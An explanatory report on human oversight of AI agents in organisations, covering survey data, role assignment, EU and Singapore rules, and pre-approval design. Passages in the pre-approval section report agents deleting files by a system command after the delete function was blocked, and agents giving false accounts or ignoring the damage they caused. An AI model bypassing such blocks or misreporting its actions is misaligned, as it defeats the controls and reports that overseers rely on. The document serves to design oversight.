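# Human oversight of AI actions in organisations: approving before, reviewing after, reviewing what is flagged, and not knowing who oversees

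## What it means for people to oversee AI actions, and how common each model is

Human oversight of AI actions means people permitting, checking or reversing what an AI system does on an organisation's behalf. For a long time, most office AI produced text, scores or forecasts, and an employee decided what to do with them. Many organisations now also let AI systems carry out work themselves by connecting them to email, databases, payment software and servers.

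An *AI action* is a step an AI system takes that changes something outside itself, such as a payment, a deletion, a message or a command to a computer. An *AI agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of such actions towards a goal, using software tools.

### Advising and acting

An AI system that advises a purchasing department might read a supplier's email and tell an employee that the supplier seems to have changed banks. If the system is wrong, nothing happens unless the employee believes it and edits the supplier's record, so the employee serves as a check without anyone having to design one. An AI agent edits the record itself, so there is a human check only if somebody has built one, such as a pause before the edit, a log that a person reads, or an alarm.

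AI already commonly takes actions in IT operations. Help Net Security's *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations* (2026) reports on a survey by the software company Ivanti of 1,500 IT professionals in six countries. About half reported AI that adjusts performance settings on its own (52%), disconnects risky devices from the network (50%), restarts services (47%) or applies patches (46%). About 16% had seen an AI error get past their team and reach live systems.

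In practice, the line between advice and action is less clear. *Humans at the Helm of AI*, a report by the analyst firm HFS Research, surveyed 505 senior executives at Global 2000 companies, a list of the world's largest listed firms, about how much autonomy their AI had. Some 23% used it mostly for insights or recommendations, 31% had it automate defined tasks under human oversight, 19% shared control with it over longer workflows, 20% gave it partial autonomy in select processes, and 7% gave it high autonomy in critical workflows. But 14% of the executives said that AI recommendations often carry more weight than human judgement when the two differ. Where staff routinely follow recommendations, the mistakes of an AI that only advises take effect almost as directly as those of an AI that acts, and the employee in between provides no real check.

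### One change of bank details under each arrangement

Suppose a company has an AI purchasing agent that handles orders, invoices and supplier records. An email arrives, apparently from a supplier, with a request to pay future invoices into a new bank account. The agent starts to replace the account number in the supplier's record. The email is a forgery and the new account belongs to a thief. If the change goes through, the next payment run will send the thief the money the company owes the supplier.

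Under *pre-approval*, an action waits until a person allows it. The agent prepares the change, and the software shows an employee the old and new account numbers and the email. The record stays the same unless the employee approves the change. The employee can call the supplier on the phone number already on file, learn that the supplier hasn't changed banks, and refuse. But if the employee only glances at a plausible email and clicks "allow", the company pays the thief.

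*Post-hoc review* means that a person examines actions, usually a selection of them, after they have taken effect. The agent changes the number at once and the software logs the change. On Friday a reviewer checks some of the week's log entries. The reviewer catches the fraud only if this change is among them and they recognise it as fraudulent. If the payment run was on Thursday, the reviewer can still correct the record and call the bank, but the first payment has already gone out.

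In *flagged-activity review*, a person looks only at actions that a rule, a detector (software that examines actions for signs of trouble), the agent or another person has singled out, and nobody reviews the rest. The company might have a rule that flags every change of bank details. Under *flag and hold*, the software stops the change until a person decides, which for that action has the same result as pre-approval. If the flag only sends an alert after the change has run, the new number is already in the record, and the reviewer has to catch a bad change before the payment run.

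An *unknown oversight role* differs from the other models because it describes a gap in knowledge. The people responsible for a system cannot say who reviews its actions, when, or with what authority. Purchasing may assume that the IT department reads the agent's log, while IT assumes that purchasing does. Or somebody may check every bank change without the manager knowing. Either way, a clerk who notices the odd account number does not know whom to tell or who has the authority to reverse the change. The company may first learn of the fraud when the real supplier asks for its money.

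Not knowing who oversees an agent is different from deciding to let it run without human review, because managers who have made that decision know that nobody reviews its actions.

Organisations have reasons to mix these arrangements. Gillespie (2026), in *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work*, gives the example of an agent that pays invoices. A manager who approves every payment is doing the accounts-payable job, but if the manager approves none, the agent may wire $5,000 to pay a spoofed invoice. For the same agent, a company might require approval for changes of bank details, review a sample of stationery orders once a week, and set an alert for unusually large invoices.

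### What ISACA asked, and what people answered

The most direct question about how common each model is comes from the 2026 AI Pulse Poll by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit, govern and secure information technology. ISACA (2026) released the first results in March, based on answers from more than 3,400 people in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. ISACA's *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system* (2026) reports the European results, from 681 professionals who answered between 6 and 22 February.

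| Arrangement | ISACA's wording | Global (over 3,400) | Europe (681) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-approval | humans approve most AI-generated actions before execution | 36% | 40% |
| Post-hoc review | humans review selected decisions or patterns after execution | 26% | 26% |
| Flagged-activity review | humans intervene only when alerted to potential issues | 11% | not given |
| Unknown oversight role | do not know how humans oversee AI decision-making | 20% | not given |

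The European share for pre-approval is four points higher, but this is weak evidence that European practice differs, because even a random sample of 681 people has a margin of error of nearly four points either way. The same poll also found that 20% did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm, which is easy to confuse with the 20% who do not know how people oversee AI.

The four global shares add up to 93%, and ISACA did not explain the other 7%. That remainder may include organisations that knowingly let AI act with no human review, but ISACA published no share for them.

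Infosecurity Magazine's *Most Cybersecurity Staff Don’t Know How Fast They Could Stop a Cyber-Attack* changed the meaning of two of ISACA's survey answers by rewording them. It reported that 36% of those surveyed said humans "must approve" most AI actions, and that in 26% of cases AI activity was "only reviewed after" the event. ISACA's respondents had described what people do, but "must" implies a rule enforced by software or a policy. Plenty of organisations have the rule or the habit, but not both. The second phrase omits the word "selected", as does ISACA's own European release, which suggests that someone reviews everything the AI did, when the survey answer covered only a selection.

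ISACA's framing also goes somewhat beyond its data. A blog post by ISACA (2026) presents the answers under the heading that many AI-generated actions are taking place without human oversight. That may well be true, since reviewers who sample actions or wait for alerts don't see most individual actions. But the poll counted people, so it doesn't measure how many actions lack oversight. Of those people, 73% described some human role, and 20% did not know of a reviewer, which does not mean there was none.

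The poll records what respondents believe about their organisations, which limits how far anyone should rely on it. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), the May release of the full poll, likewise reports that 90% "believe" employees are using AI. An auditor may know the written policy but not whether staff follow it when they are busy, and a security engineer may know one system well and nothing about the others. Two people from the same company could therefore give different answers in good faith.

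The question also makes each respondent choose one description for a whole organisation. A company with the mixed arrangement described above, which holds bank changes for approval, samples small orders and sets alerts on large invoices, fits three of the answers. Its respondent would probably choose the arrangement that covers the most actions, or the one that comes to mind first. "Most" could also describe either an organisation that approves 55% of actions or one that approves all of them, and the 45% that the first doesn't approve could include every payment.

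The poll did not measure whether any of the review works. The 36% includes both the employee who rings the supplier and the one who just clicks "allow". In HFS's survey, only 18% of executives said that leaders and teams have clear visibility into how AI arrives at decisions. An approver without that visibility can still catch a wrong account number by checking it elsewhere, but has little basis for spotting a fault in the agent's reasoning.

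### Why other surveys give other numbers

Gillespie reports a survey commissioned by Zapier, which sells workflow automation, including a feature that pauses a workflow for human approval. In July 2026, the research firm Centiment surveyed 518 American directors, vice-presidents and top executives who knew about their company's decisions on AI. Their companies all had at least 100 employees and a formal AI governance policy. Of the respondents, 26% said their company approved every AI-powered action that people could feasibly review by hand, and 29% said people approved most actions. About 30% said AI acted alone on most tasks and people stepped in only for high-stakes ones, and 15% said their company had no human approval.

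The first two groups total 55%, well above ISACA's 36% for pre-approval. Part of the gap probably comes from the sample, which excluded companies without a governance policy. Part may come from the answer options, which divide companies by how much people approve and don't include review afterwards. A company that lets its agent act and inspects a sample of its actions every week would have to be counted in another group, perhaps the 15% that Gillespie describes as giving AI "full, unsupervised autonomy". The four shares add up to 100%, so there is also no share for executives who did not know.

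In the largest of these surveys, by contrast, more than half of respondents said that their teams' AI can act within defined rules without routine review, or can finish whole processes with no human approval. The share ranged from 54% for generative tools, which write text or code, to 59% for chatbots and virtual agents. The market research firm Vanson Bourne interviewed 3,600 business decision-makers for Avanade, a technology consultancy, in August and September 2026. They came from 11 markets, according to *79 PERCENT OF APAC FIRMS SAY AI SPENDING IS TOO INCREMENTAL* (Gadgets Magazine, 2026). *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that they all worked at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and that they were asked about the AI their own teams use, one type at a time.

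That majority combines two different situations. The Tribune's *Indian companies trust AI with greater autonomy* reports that, across all markets, 19% said generative AI completes defined processes from end to end without routine human approval, and 29% said their organisation requires explicit approval before it acts. If these answers belong to the same question as the 54%, then about 35% have AI that acts inside set rules without routine review. Those teams could still use flagged-activity review, because an agent can run without routine review and still set off an alert when it touches a bank account. The 54% can therefore include teams whose AI is still monitored. Pogorelec cautions that managers reporting on their own teams describe what they believe is running, and this applies to ISACA's poll too.

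Two figures from HFS Research on human oversight are not comparable. In *Humans at the Helm of AI*, which it made with the technology services company Altimetrik, 53% of the 505 executives chose human-in-the-loop processes, meaning processes with a person in the decision, as one of the top three ways their organisation builds trust in AI. HFS Research calls this their "primary" mechanism, but the 53% includes people who would have ranked it third. The figure also doesn't show whether the person is involved before or after the action. For a separate report with Genpact, another services company, HFS surveyed 545 senior executives in 11 industries. According to Express Computer's *92% of executives say Agentic AI will fundamentally change business operations*, nearly 80% of organisations in that survey run their AI agents in supervised modes, with humans keeping final approval over most actions.

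The share that comes closest to pre-approval is 29%, 36%, 55% or nearly 80%, depending on the survey. Averaging these figures would be misleading because the surveys measured different things. ISACA asked control professionals about AI-generated actions across an organisation, Avanade's figure is about one type of AI in the respondent's own team, and Genpact's is about agents in particular, which companies may supervise more closely because they are new. Executives who set the policy may also see more approval than the auditors who look for evidence of it. The sponsors also have an interest in the subject: Zapier sells approval tools, the consultancies sell help with AI, and ISACA used its press releases to promote its own AI courses and credentials.

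Despite the differences, some fairly modest conclusions hold. Pre-approval is common, and so is AI that acts before any person has checked the action. Anyone who wants to know which arrangement covers a particular agent will have to find out inside the organisation.

### A purchasing agent in numbers

None of these surveys shows how much harm each model prevents or what it costs. To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose the purchasing agent takes 10,000 actions a month and 10 of them are harmful, like the change to the thief's bank account. Each harmful action costs the company $20,000 if nobody undoes it. These figures are invented and are not estimates of how often real agents go wrong.

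With no review, the company loses $200,000 a month. One in a thousand actions is harmful, so a person who reviewed every action would see an average of 999 harmless ones for each harmful one. The loss under any kind of review depends on how many of the ten harmful actions reach a person in time, and on the *catch rate*, the share of harmful actions shown to a reviewer that the reviewer stops or reports. If all ten reach a reviewer who stops seven, the loss falls to $60,000. If only two reach a reviewer with the same catch rate, an average of 1.4 are stopped and the company still loses about $172,000. These figures exclude the cost of the reviewer's time.

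## Finding out and assigning who oversees each system

When a manager doesn't know who checks the purchasing agent's work, the company could be in one of three situations, and each needs a different fix.

The company may find that nobody reviews the agent and that every bank change goes straight into the supplier's record. It then has to set up a review.

Somebody may already review the changes but never have mentioned it. An accounts-payable clerk, for example, might routinely ring suppliers about new account numbers. When the clerk goes on holiday, the check stops and nobody notices. The company only has to write the arrangement down, tell people about it and find the clerk a deputy.

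A company may also have named a reviewer who can't do the job. The reviewer may have 300 changes to approve in a morning, or a screen that shows the new account number without the email that prompted the change. Some reviewers can see that a change is wrong but need a manager's permission to refuse it. On paper this company looks better than the other two, so its problem is the easiest to miss.

### Asking for the last rejected action

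A quick way to tell these situations apart is to ask both the staff who handle suppliers and their manager which action was last rejected, when, and by whom. If everyone names another department and nobody can produce an example, probably nobody reviews. If the manager doesn't know but a clerk finds a recently refused change, there is a review that others don't know about. If everyone immediately names the same person but that person can't recall refusing anything, the reviewer may lack time, information or authority.

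To find out which of these is missing, it helps to ask the reviewer to open the last change they approved and explain what they looked at and how long it took. If they have ever refused something, it also helps to check whether the refusal held. In the survey by HFS Research, only 26% of executives said that human judgement ultimately prevails when it differs from an AI recommendation, while 30% said joint reviews settle the matter and 29% said it depends on the function or process. A joint review may suit a decision that can wait a week, but a clerk who refuses a bank change on the morning of a payment run needs to know that the refusal stands.

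A month without refusals is more alarming when the reviewer sees every action than when they see a small sample. Suppose again that 10 of the agent's 10,000 monthly actions are harmful, and that a reviewer refuses 70% of the harmful actions they see and nothing else. A reviewer who sees all 10,000 would refuse about seven a month, and the chance of a month with no refusals would be below one in a thousand. A reviewer who sees a random 500 would refuse about one every three months, and about 70% of months would have no refusals.

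### Who people think is responsible

Surveys on accountability mostly ask who at the top of an organisation is accountable for AI. ISACA asked its 3,400 respondents who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm or serious error. Of these, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer, and 13% the chief information security officer, while 20% did not know. ISACA's release does not list the answers of the remaining 21%.

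A person can be responsible in this sense without reviewing anything. Board members may have to explain a fraud to shareholders, but they don't see the new account number on the day the agent enters it. Only 38% of practitioners are confident in their board's understanding of AI risks, according to Ulrika Dellrud, a privacy executive quoted in ISACA's *Amid nonstop headlines and hype, what’s really happening with AI inside organizations* (2026).

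Executives report clearer ownership than ISACA's auditors and security staff do. When HFS Research asked who ultimately owns accountability for AI strategy and outcomes, 37% named the technology function, 22% a chief AI officer and 6% the chief executive or executive committee. None chose "no clear owner". HFS asked about strategy and outcomes, whereas ISACA asked about harm, and senior executives are more likely than auditors to know who holds a title. Even so, the zero is hard to accept, because 25% of respondents at organisations with less mature AI in the same survey named a lack of clear AI ownership as a problem.

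Executives responsible for AI often say they don't fully control it. For IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives in 33 geographies between January and April 2026. Two-thirds said they were accountable for outcomes in systems they "don't fully control". ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information* described these as systems they "can't realistically supervise", which is a stronger claim. An executive may not fully control a system that a supplier runs, but still have staff who supervise it well.

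IBM's figures come mainly from large organisations, with average revenue of $14.4 billion and about 33,500 employees, so they may not apply to smaller ones. IBM also sells AI and consulting, and its report recommends the kind of built-in controls it can supply. IBM (2026) states in its press release that organisations with such controls have 25% fewer incidents. IBM scored governance on seven features together, including ownership, access controls, monitoring and procedures for undoing changes, so its analysis can't show how much of this difference is due to having a named owner. IBM also cautions in the full report that its findings are associations and don't prove causes.

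A survey by the consultancy Deloitte suggests the same, with similar limits. It covered 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, all directly involved in their organisation's AI programmes, and 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for AI agents. Respondents rated their own organisations, and Deloitte sells help with improving AI governance.

### Listing the systems that can act

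A company can't assign a reviewer to an agent it doesn't know about, so it should start by listing every AI system that can change something outside itself. The list can leave out systems that only read or draft. Agents that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard need particular care because they can do almost anything their users can, whatever their intended purpose.

The IT department's records will miss some of these systems. In IBM's survey, 70% of executives said that teams deploy technology faster than IT can track it, and more than two-thirds said that business units bypass IT to adopt AI. For Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), the research firm Apprize360 surveyed 292 executives and 492 office workers in seven countries in March 2026. About 90% of the executives were confident that they could see which AI tools people used in their organisation, but 52% of the workers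 had used AI tools for work without approval, ranging from 31% in France to 67% in the United States.

Okta sells software for managing the identities and access rights of people and agents, so it gains when companies worry about hidden tools. The two groups may not have worked for the same companies, and many of the unapproved tools were probably chatbots that can't take actions. The survey therefore doesn't show how many hidden agents there are, but it does suggest that searching for them is much more reliable than trusting an executive's confidence.

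An agent's access is often easier to find than the agent itself. Administrators of email and cloud storage can usually see which outside applications employees have connected to their accounts. IT can list the service accounts (logins made for software) and API keys (codes that let one program use another). Expense claims show subscriptions to AI products. Suppliers also add agents to software that a company already has, so the company needs to check each business system for new AI features.

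After that, the company has to ask its staff. Okta found that most workers who used unapproved tools did so because their own accounts were easier to use (80%) or because their team considered it normal (78%), and 57% said the approval process was too slow or difficult. Only 6% said they did not know they needed approval, so reminding staff of the rules will probably uncover few unapproved tools. A short form, a quick answer and a promise not to punish anyone who comes forward should uncover more.

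Large companies will need software for the list. Respondents to IBM's survey expected to have an average of 1,661 agents each by 2027, 38% more than at the time of the survey, which implies they already had about 1,200. Writing 1,200 role records by hand would be impractical, but 200 identical agents that sort customer emails can share one record if they have the same permissions and reviewer.

### Recording what each agent can do

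The next step is to list each agent's permissions and the credentials (passwords, keys and accounts) it uses to exercise them. An agent's purpose is a poor guide to its permissions. Somebody may have installed the purchasing agent to match invoices but given it full access to supplier records because that was quicker to set up.

The most detailed official advice on this is in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). It recommends that each agent have its own identity, that a central system issue and track these identities, and that each identity be tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. If an agent uses a clerk's login to change bank details, the log will show that the clerk changed them. In Okta's survey, 16% of workers had shared login credentials or passwords with an AI tool in the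 previous six months.

IMDA also advises that people should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. Under this rule, a clerk who can't release payments can't create an agent that can. The rule is harder to apply when an agent acts for several users with different permissions, which IMDA acknowledges current identity systems don't handle well. If one employee may edit supplier records and another may release payments, an agent working for both could end up able to do both, which would remove the separation that protects the company from fraud. Until those systems improve, the company can check each agent's combined permissions and remove any combination it would not allow one employee to have.

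### Naming people and setting response times

Each agent, or group of identical agents, needs people in four roles:

- The owner decides what the agent may do, pays for its review and answers for it to senior management.
- The reviewer examines actions and can refuse or reverse them.
- The deputy does the reviewer's work when the reviewer is away, with the same training and access.
- The stopper can switch the agent off, usually by disabling its account.

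In a small company, one person can hold two of these roles, but the reviewer and the deputy must be different people. The person who can stop the system often works in IT, because a reviewer in purchasing rarely has the rights to disable an account. Many organisations seem not to have settled how to stop a system. According to IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI*, 39% of ISACA's respondents did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down an AI system.

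The entries should be people's names. IMDA's option of tying an agent to a department helps with tracking, but a clerk with an urgent question still has to find out who to ask there. Tying it to a supervising agent doesn't settle who the overseer is, since somebody has to oversee the supervising agent too.

A case study in IMDA's framework from the accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore shows how a company can divide oversight. PwC built a system of three agents that draft sections of internal reports. The use case owner confirms that the system suits its purpose and ensures that human oversight is in place. A technology risk team advises on controls and access rights, and the team that built the system maintains and monitors it. The employees who use it check and approve each draft before anybody relies on it. If the agents changed records or moved money instead of writing text, the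 company would also have to decide who can stop them and how fast.

The company should set response times according to when a mistake becomes hard to undo. If the payment run is at 2 pm on Thursday, a reviewer who promises an answer "within two working days" may answer a Wednesday alert after the money has gone. The company also has to decide what happens if neither the reviewer nor the deputy answers. IMDA recommends denying the action by default when supervisors are unreachable, or when an agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval policy covers. Blocking a bank change usually does little harm, because the company can go on paying the old account until someone checks. For other agents, the default can be harmful, as when software waits overnight for permission to disconnect an infected computer, so the owner should think through such cases in advance.

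Finally, for each decision, the reviewer records the action, the date, what they checked, and the reason for any refusal. The agent's own log can't replace this record, because it shows that a change went through but not whether anyone looked at it. The reviewer's records also let someone answer the question about the last rejected action in a minute.

According to IBM's report, a new agent must be registered, owned, observable and stoppable before anyone deploys it. This rule doesn't require a reviewer, so a company could follow it fully and still not know who checks the agent's actions.

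### A role record for the purchasing agent

The record below brings these steps together for the purchasing agent. The people and figures are invented.

| Entry | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| What it can do | Place orders of up to $5,000, prepare changes to supplier records, add matched invoices to the payment run |
| What it can't do | Change bank details without approval, release the payment run, create users |
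| Credentials | Its own account, issued by IT and renewed every 90 days; no employee passwords |
| Owner | Joan Whitlock, head of purchasing |
| Reviewer | Martin Oduya, accounts payable; six hours a week set aside |
| Deputy | Elena Kraus, accounts payable; same training and access |
| Who can stop it | IT duty engineer, at any hour, by disabling the account; any employee can ask for this |
| What the reviewer examines | Every change of bank details, before it takes effect; 100 stationery orders a week, afterwards; every invoice above $10,000, on alert |
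| What the reviewer sees | Old and new account numbers, the supplier's message, the phone number already on file |
| Authority | Can refuse any change, cancel any order and remove any invoice from the run; only the finance director can overrule, in writing |
| Response times | Bank changes: one working day. Large invoices: four working hours, and always before the run at 2 pm on Thursday. Sampled orders: by Friday evening |
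| If nobody answers | The bank details stay as they were and the invoice stays out of the run |
| Where decisions go | Review register in the finance system, which the agent can't edit |
| Last rejected action | 29 September 2026: new bank account for a packaging supplier. Martin Oduya rang the number on file, and the supplier had not asked for a change |
| Next check of this record | 4 January 2027, or sooner if the agent gains a permission or anyone named here changes jobs |

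The six hours come from the expected weekly workload. Ten bank changes at ten minutes each take 100 minutes, 100 orders at two minutes each take 200, and six large invoices at ten minutes each take 60, which makes 360 minutes. If bank changes double, the reviewer needs another 100 minutes a week, and the owner has to find that time or let the agent do less.

### What European law and Singapore's guidance ask for

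The European Union's AI Act makes part of this compulsory for systems it calls high-risk. It divides the duties between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work.

Article 14, as reproduced in INNOQ's *Human Oversight*, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that the person assigned to oversight must be able to do five things: understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor how it runs, stay aware of the tendency to trust automated output too much, interpret that output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

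The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such systems to monitor them and to assign oversight to individual people who are competent and trained for the job, have the authority to do it and get the support they need. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, a law firm's summary, organisations must also suspend a system and inform the provider and the authorities if its use may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months, according to INNOQ's *Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. The system generates these logs, so an organisation could keep all of them and still have no record of what its reviewers decided.

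Article 26 of the EU AI Act lets deployers organise their own resources to carry out the oversight measures that the provider has specified, and it does not prescribe a deputy or a general response time. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that teams asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. But a chart doesn't show whether anybody on it has been trained on the system or can overrule it.

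These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the purchasing agent is probably not one. The category covers AI in certain regulated products and in listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and paying suppliers is not among those uses. Classification depends more on what a system does than on its technology. IAPP contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. If the company also let its purchasing agent screen job applications, it would have to reconsider the classification.

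The main high-risk duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that the duties cover. The amendments kept the duty to assign competent people with authority, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Guides written before the summer of 2026 may still give the old deadline.

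Singapore's framework covers a wider range of systems but has less force, because it is guidance to organisations. The country's digital ministry announced it in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA expanded it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It applies to AI agents in general, so it would cover the purchasing agent. IMDA suggests duties for four groups: leaders set the permitted uses and the escalation process, product teams build and monitor the agent, security teams set baseline protections and test them, and users follow the rules and report problems. Elsewhere, IMDA calls for human approval of payments, permanent deletions and other actions that are hard to undo. But none of the listed duties is to approve or reverse a particular action, so a company that copied the four groups into its policy would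 still have to name its reviewers.

Agents supplied by other companies complicate the division of work under both texts. In HFS's survey, 80% of executives said accountability is unclear when a partner makes a wrong decision. IMDA advises organisations to settle obligations in the contract and to ask suppliers for logs and a separate identity for each agent. If a supplier can't provide these, the organisation should consider another product or give the agent less access. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, by default confines agents that come with purchased software to that software, which limits how much its own staff have to oversee.

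### Whether a named reviewer becomes a scapegoat

Naming one person as the overseer risks blaming them for other people's decisions. The harm may have begun with whoever gave the agent too much access, bought a system that hides the supplier's message, or decided that one employee could check 300 changes in a morning. But after a fraud, investigators will find the reviewer's name beside the approval. HFS Research warns that a person who approves AI output without being able to examine it ends up accountable for a decision "they were never actually equipped to make". A company may even prefer this, because naming a reviewer in a register costs much less than hiring another employee.

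Reviewers who expect to take the blame have reason to refuse anything unusual, or to hide mistakes that colleagues could still have fixed. Capable people may avoid the role.

The usual reply is that the company must assign authority and resources along with the name. The AI Act requires this for high-risk systems, where overseers must have authority and support as well as competence. The role record's entries for reserved hours, information and authority serve the same purpose. They commit the owner as much as the reviewer, and an investigator can compare them with what happened. If Martin Oduya approves a forged bank change without ringing the supplier, although he had the time and the number, the mistake is his. But suppose Joan Whitlock, the owner, has asked him to approve all 10,000 of the agent's monthly actions. At two minutes each, they would take 333 hours. His six hours a week come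 to about 26 hours a month, enough for 780 actions, or 8%. Whitlock is then responsible for the other 92%, even if Oduya's name is on the approvals.

This reply works only if managers keep to the record, and a busy manager can easily take back the six hours without changing the entry. Seniority doesn't solve the problem either, since two-thirds of IBM's technology executives answer for systems they don't fully control. A stronger safeguard is to let reviewers hand the role back in writing when they lose the time or access they need, and to have IT suspend the agent's riskier permissions until the owner restores that time or access or finds another reviewer. The owner then loses some of the agent's usefulness straight away, which is a better incentive than the chance of blame after a fraud.

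Some harm will get past even a reviewer who has everything they need. For example, a thief might have replaced the phone number on file months earlier, so when the reviewer calls to check, they reach the thief. Blaming the reviewer would be unfair and would distract from asking who can change phone numbers without a check.

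## Approving actions before they happen

Martin Oduya, the reviewer in the role record, can stop a forged bank change only if he sees it before it takes effect, and pre-approval holds the change until he has reviewed it. This arrangement is common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that 15 of 21 agent systems in production use ask a person for approval during a task.

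### From proposal to action

The software holds the purchasing agent's proposed change and sends Oduya a request. If he approves, it makes exactly the change he saw and records the result.

Software can sort the proposals before any reach Oduya. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one way to do this, which is to apply rules that forbid actions first, then rules that allow low-risk ones, and leave the rest to a person. The company could forbid the agent from releasing the payment run, allow it to reorder printer paper, and send every bank change to Oduya.

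Approval has to cover every route to the same result. If the agent has a password for the supplier database, it can write the new account number there and Oduya never gets a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem on programmers' computers. It draws on 290 public reports of AI agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. In some of these, the software blocked an agent's built-in delete function, but the agent deleted the file with an ordinary system command. It is safer to give the purchasing agent an account that can propose bank changes but can't make them.

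The action that runs can also differ from the one the reviewer approved. After Oduya has read the proposal, the agent might alter it or a colleague might edit the supplier's record. Slides for a course at UT Austin give the full sequence as intent, approval, recheck and receipt. For a change to the supplier's bank details, the software would recheck the proposal and the record against what Oduya saw, and send him a new request if either had changed. After the change, it would read the account number in the record and store it as the receipt.

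The agent's own report can't be relied on as proof of what it did. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the damage, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68% of the time and gave a false account 11% of the time.

### Approving a step, a plan or a finished batch

A request can cover a single step, so that Oduya sees the actual account number just before it enters the record. But some tasks take dozens of steps, and approving each one may be as much work as doing the task. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) heard this complaint in *When Should Users Check?*, a study with eight participants. Seven of them also disliked checking only at the end, when an early mistake could have spoiled everything after it.

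Zhou and colleagues therefore built a mathematical model that places checks in between. Each check takes time, but the longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more steps the agent has to redo. They used the model to find the check points that give the lowest expected total time. In a test with 48 people, 39 preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The test measured time and preference, so it doesn't show that intermediate checks prevent more harm. If an agent emails the wrong supplier at step four, a check after step six comes too late to stop the email.

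Approving a whole plan takes only one decision, made before the agent acts, but a plan describes the agent's intentions only in general terms. "Update the records of suppliers who wrote to us this week" sounds sensible and doesn't mention an account number. Experienced programmers tend to treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, according to research reviewed in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). In the *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) experiment, many users trusted the plans for high-risk tasks, although all of those plans had faults. Involving users in planning lowered the quality of the plans overall, mostly by making good ones worse, though it helped with one plan that contained an error.

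A reviewer can also approve a finished batch of changes before it takes effect. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that does this for programming agents. The agent appears to work on the real files, but the system keeps every change in a separate area until the user accepts or discards them all. In 11 tests with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user to reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed fewer decisions from the user, and the agents succeeded as often as before.

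The purchasing agent could likewise prepare its bank changes all day and leave them for Oduya to approve at four o'clock. This works for changes that can wait and that no later step depends on. Steps that can leak information, such as reading a password or sending out a file, still need their own approval because discarding the batch doesn't undo the leak.

### Who approves, and what happens if nobody answers

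With many AI agents, the person who asked for the work also approves the actions. That person knows best what they wanted but, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, has to judge whether each step is safe while trying to get the task finished. A separate reviewer such as Oduya gains nothing from a quick approval, but he has to learn from the request what the task was.

Some companies may want their most experienced people to approve AI actions. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which cites the Financial Times, Amazon responded to a series of outages by requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that there was no such requirement, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved code written by AI. Such a requirement would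 limit the AI-assisted work a company can release to what its senior engineers have time to approve.

Programs that run unattended, such as scheduled overnight jobs, "have no one to ask", according to the UT Austin slides. The usual pop-up question is useless there, so the developer has to build a queue that holds proposals until morning. The request should also expire if neither Oduya nor his deputy answers, so that nobody approves it a week later because of an old email.

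### The case for asking first

The best argument for pre-approval is that some harm can't be undone, so a person can prevent it only before the action happens. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues knew whether the victims had recovered their files, 40% involved permanent loss (23% total and 17% partial), and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. Reviewing the action afterwards would have been too late to save all the data in the cases of permanent loss. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute, so 40% probably overstates how often agents' mistakes are permanent.

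Unlike flag and hold, approving every action doesn't require anyone to predict which ones will be harmful. This matters most for a new agent, because the company doesn't yet know what mistakes the agent makes.

Pre-approval also establishes who is responsible for an action before it happens. The record shows who approved the bank change, when, and what information they had. Holding the reviewer responsible is fair only if they had enough time and information to refuse.

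Both arguments assume that a reviewer who sees a harmful action will usually recognise it.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a large test of that assumption. Anthropic makes Claude Code, an AI agent for programmers. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They worked in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

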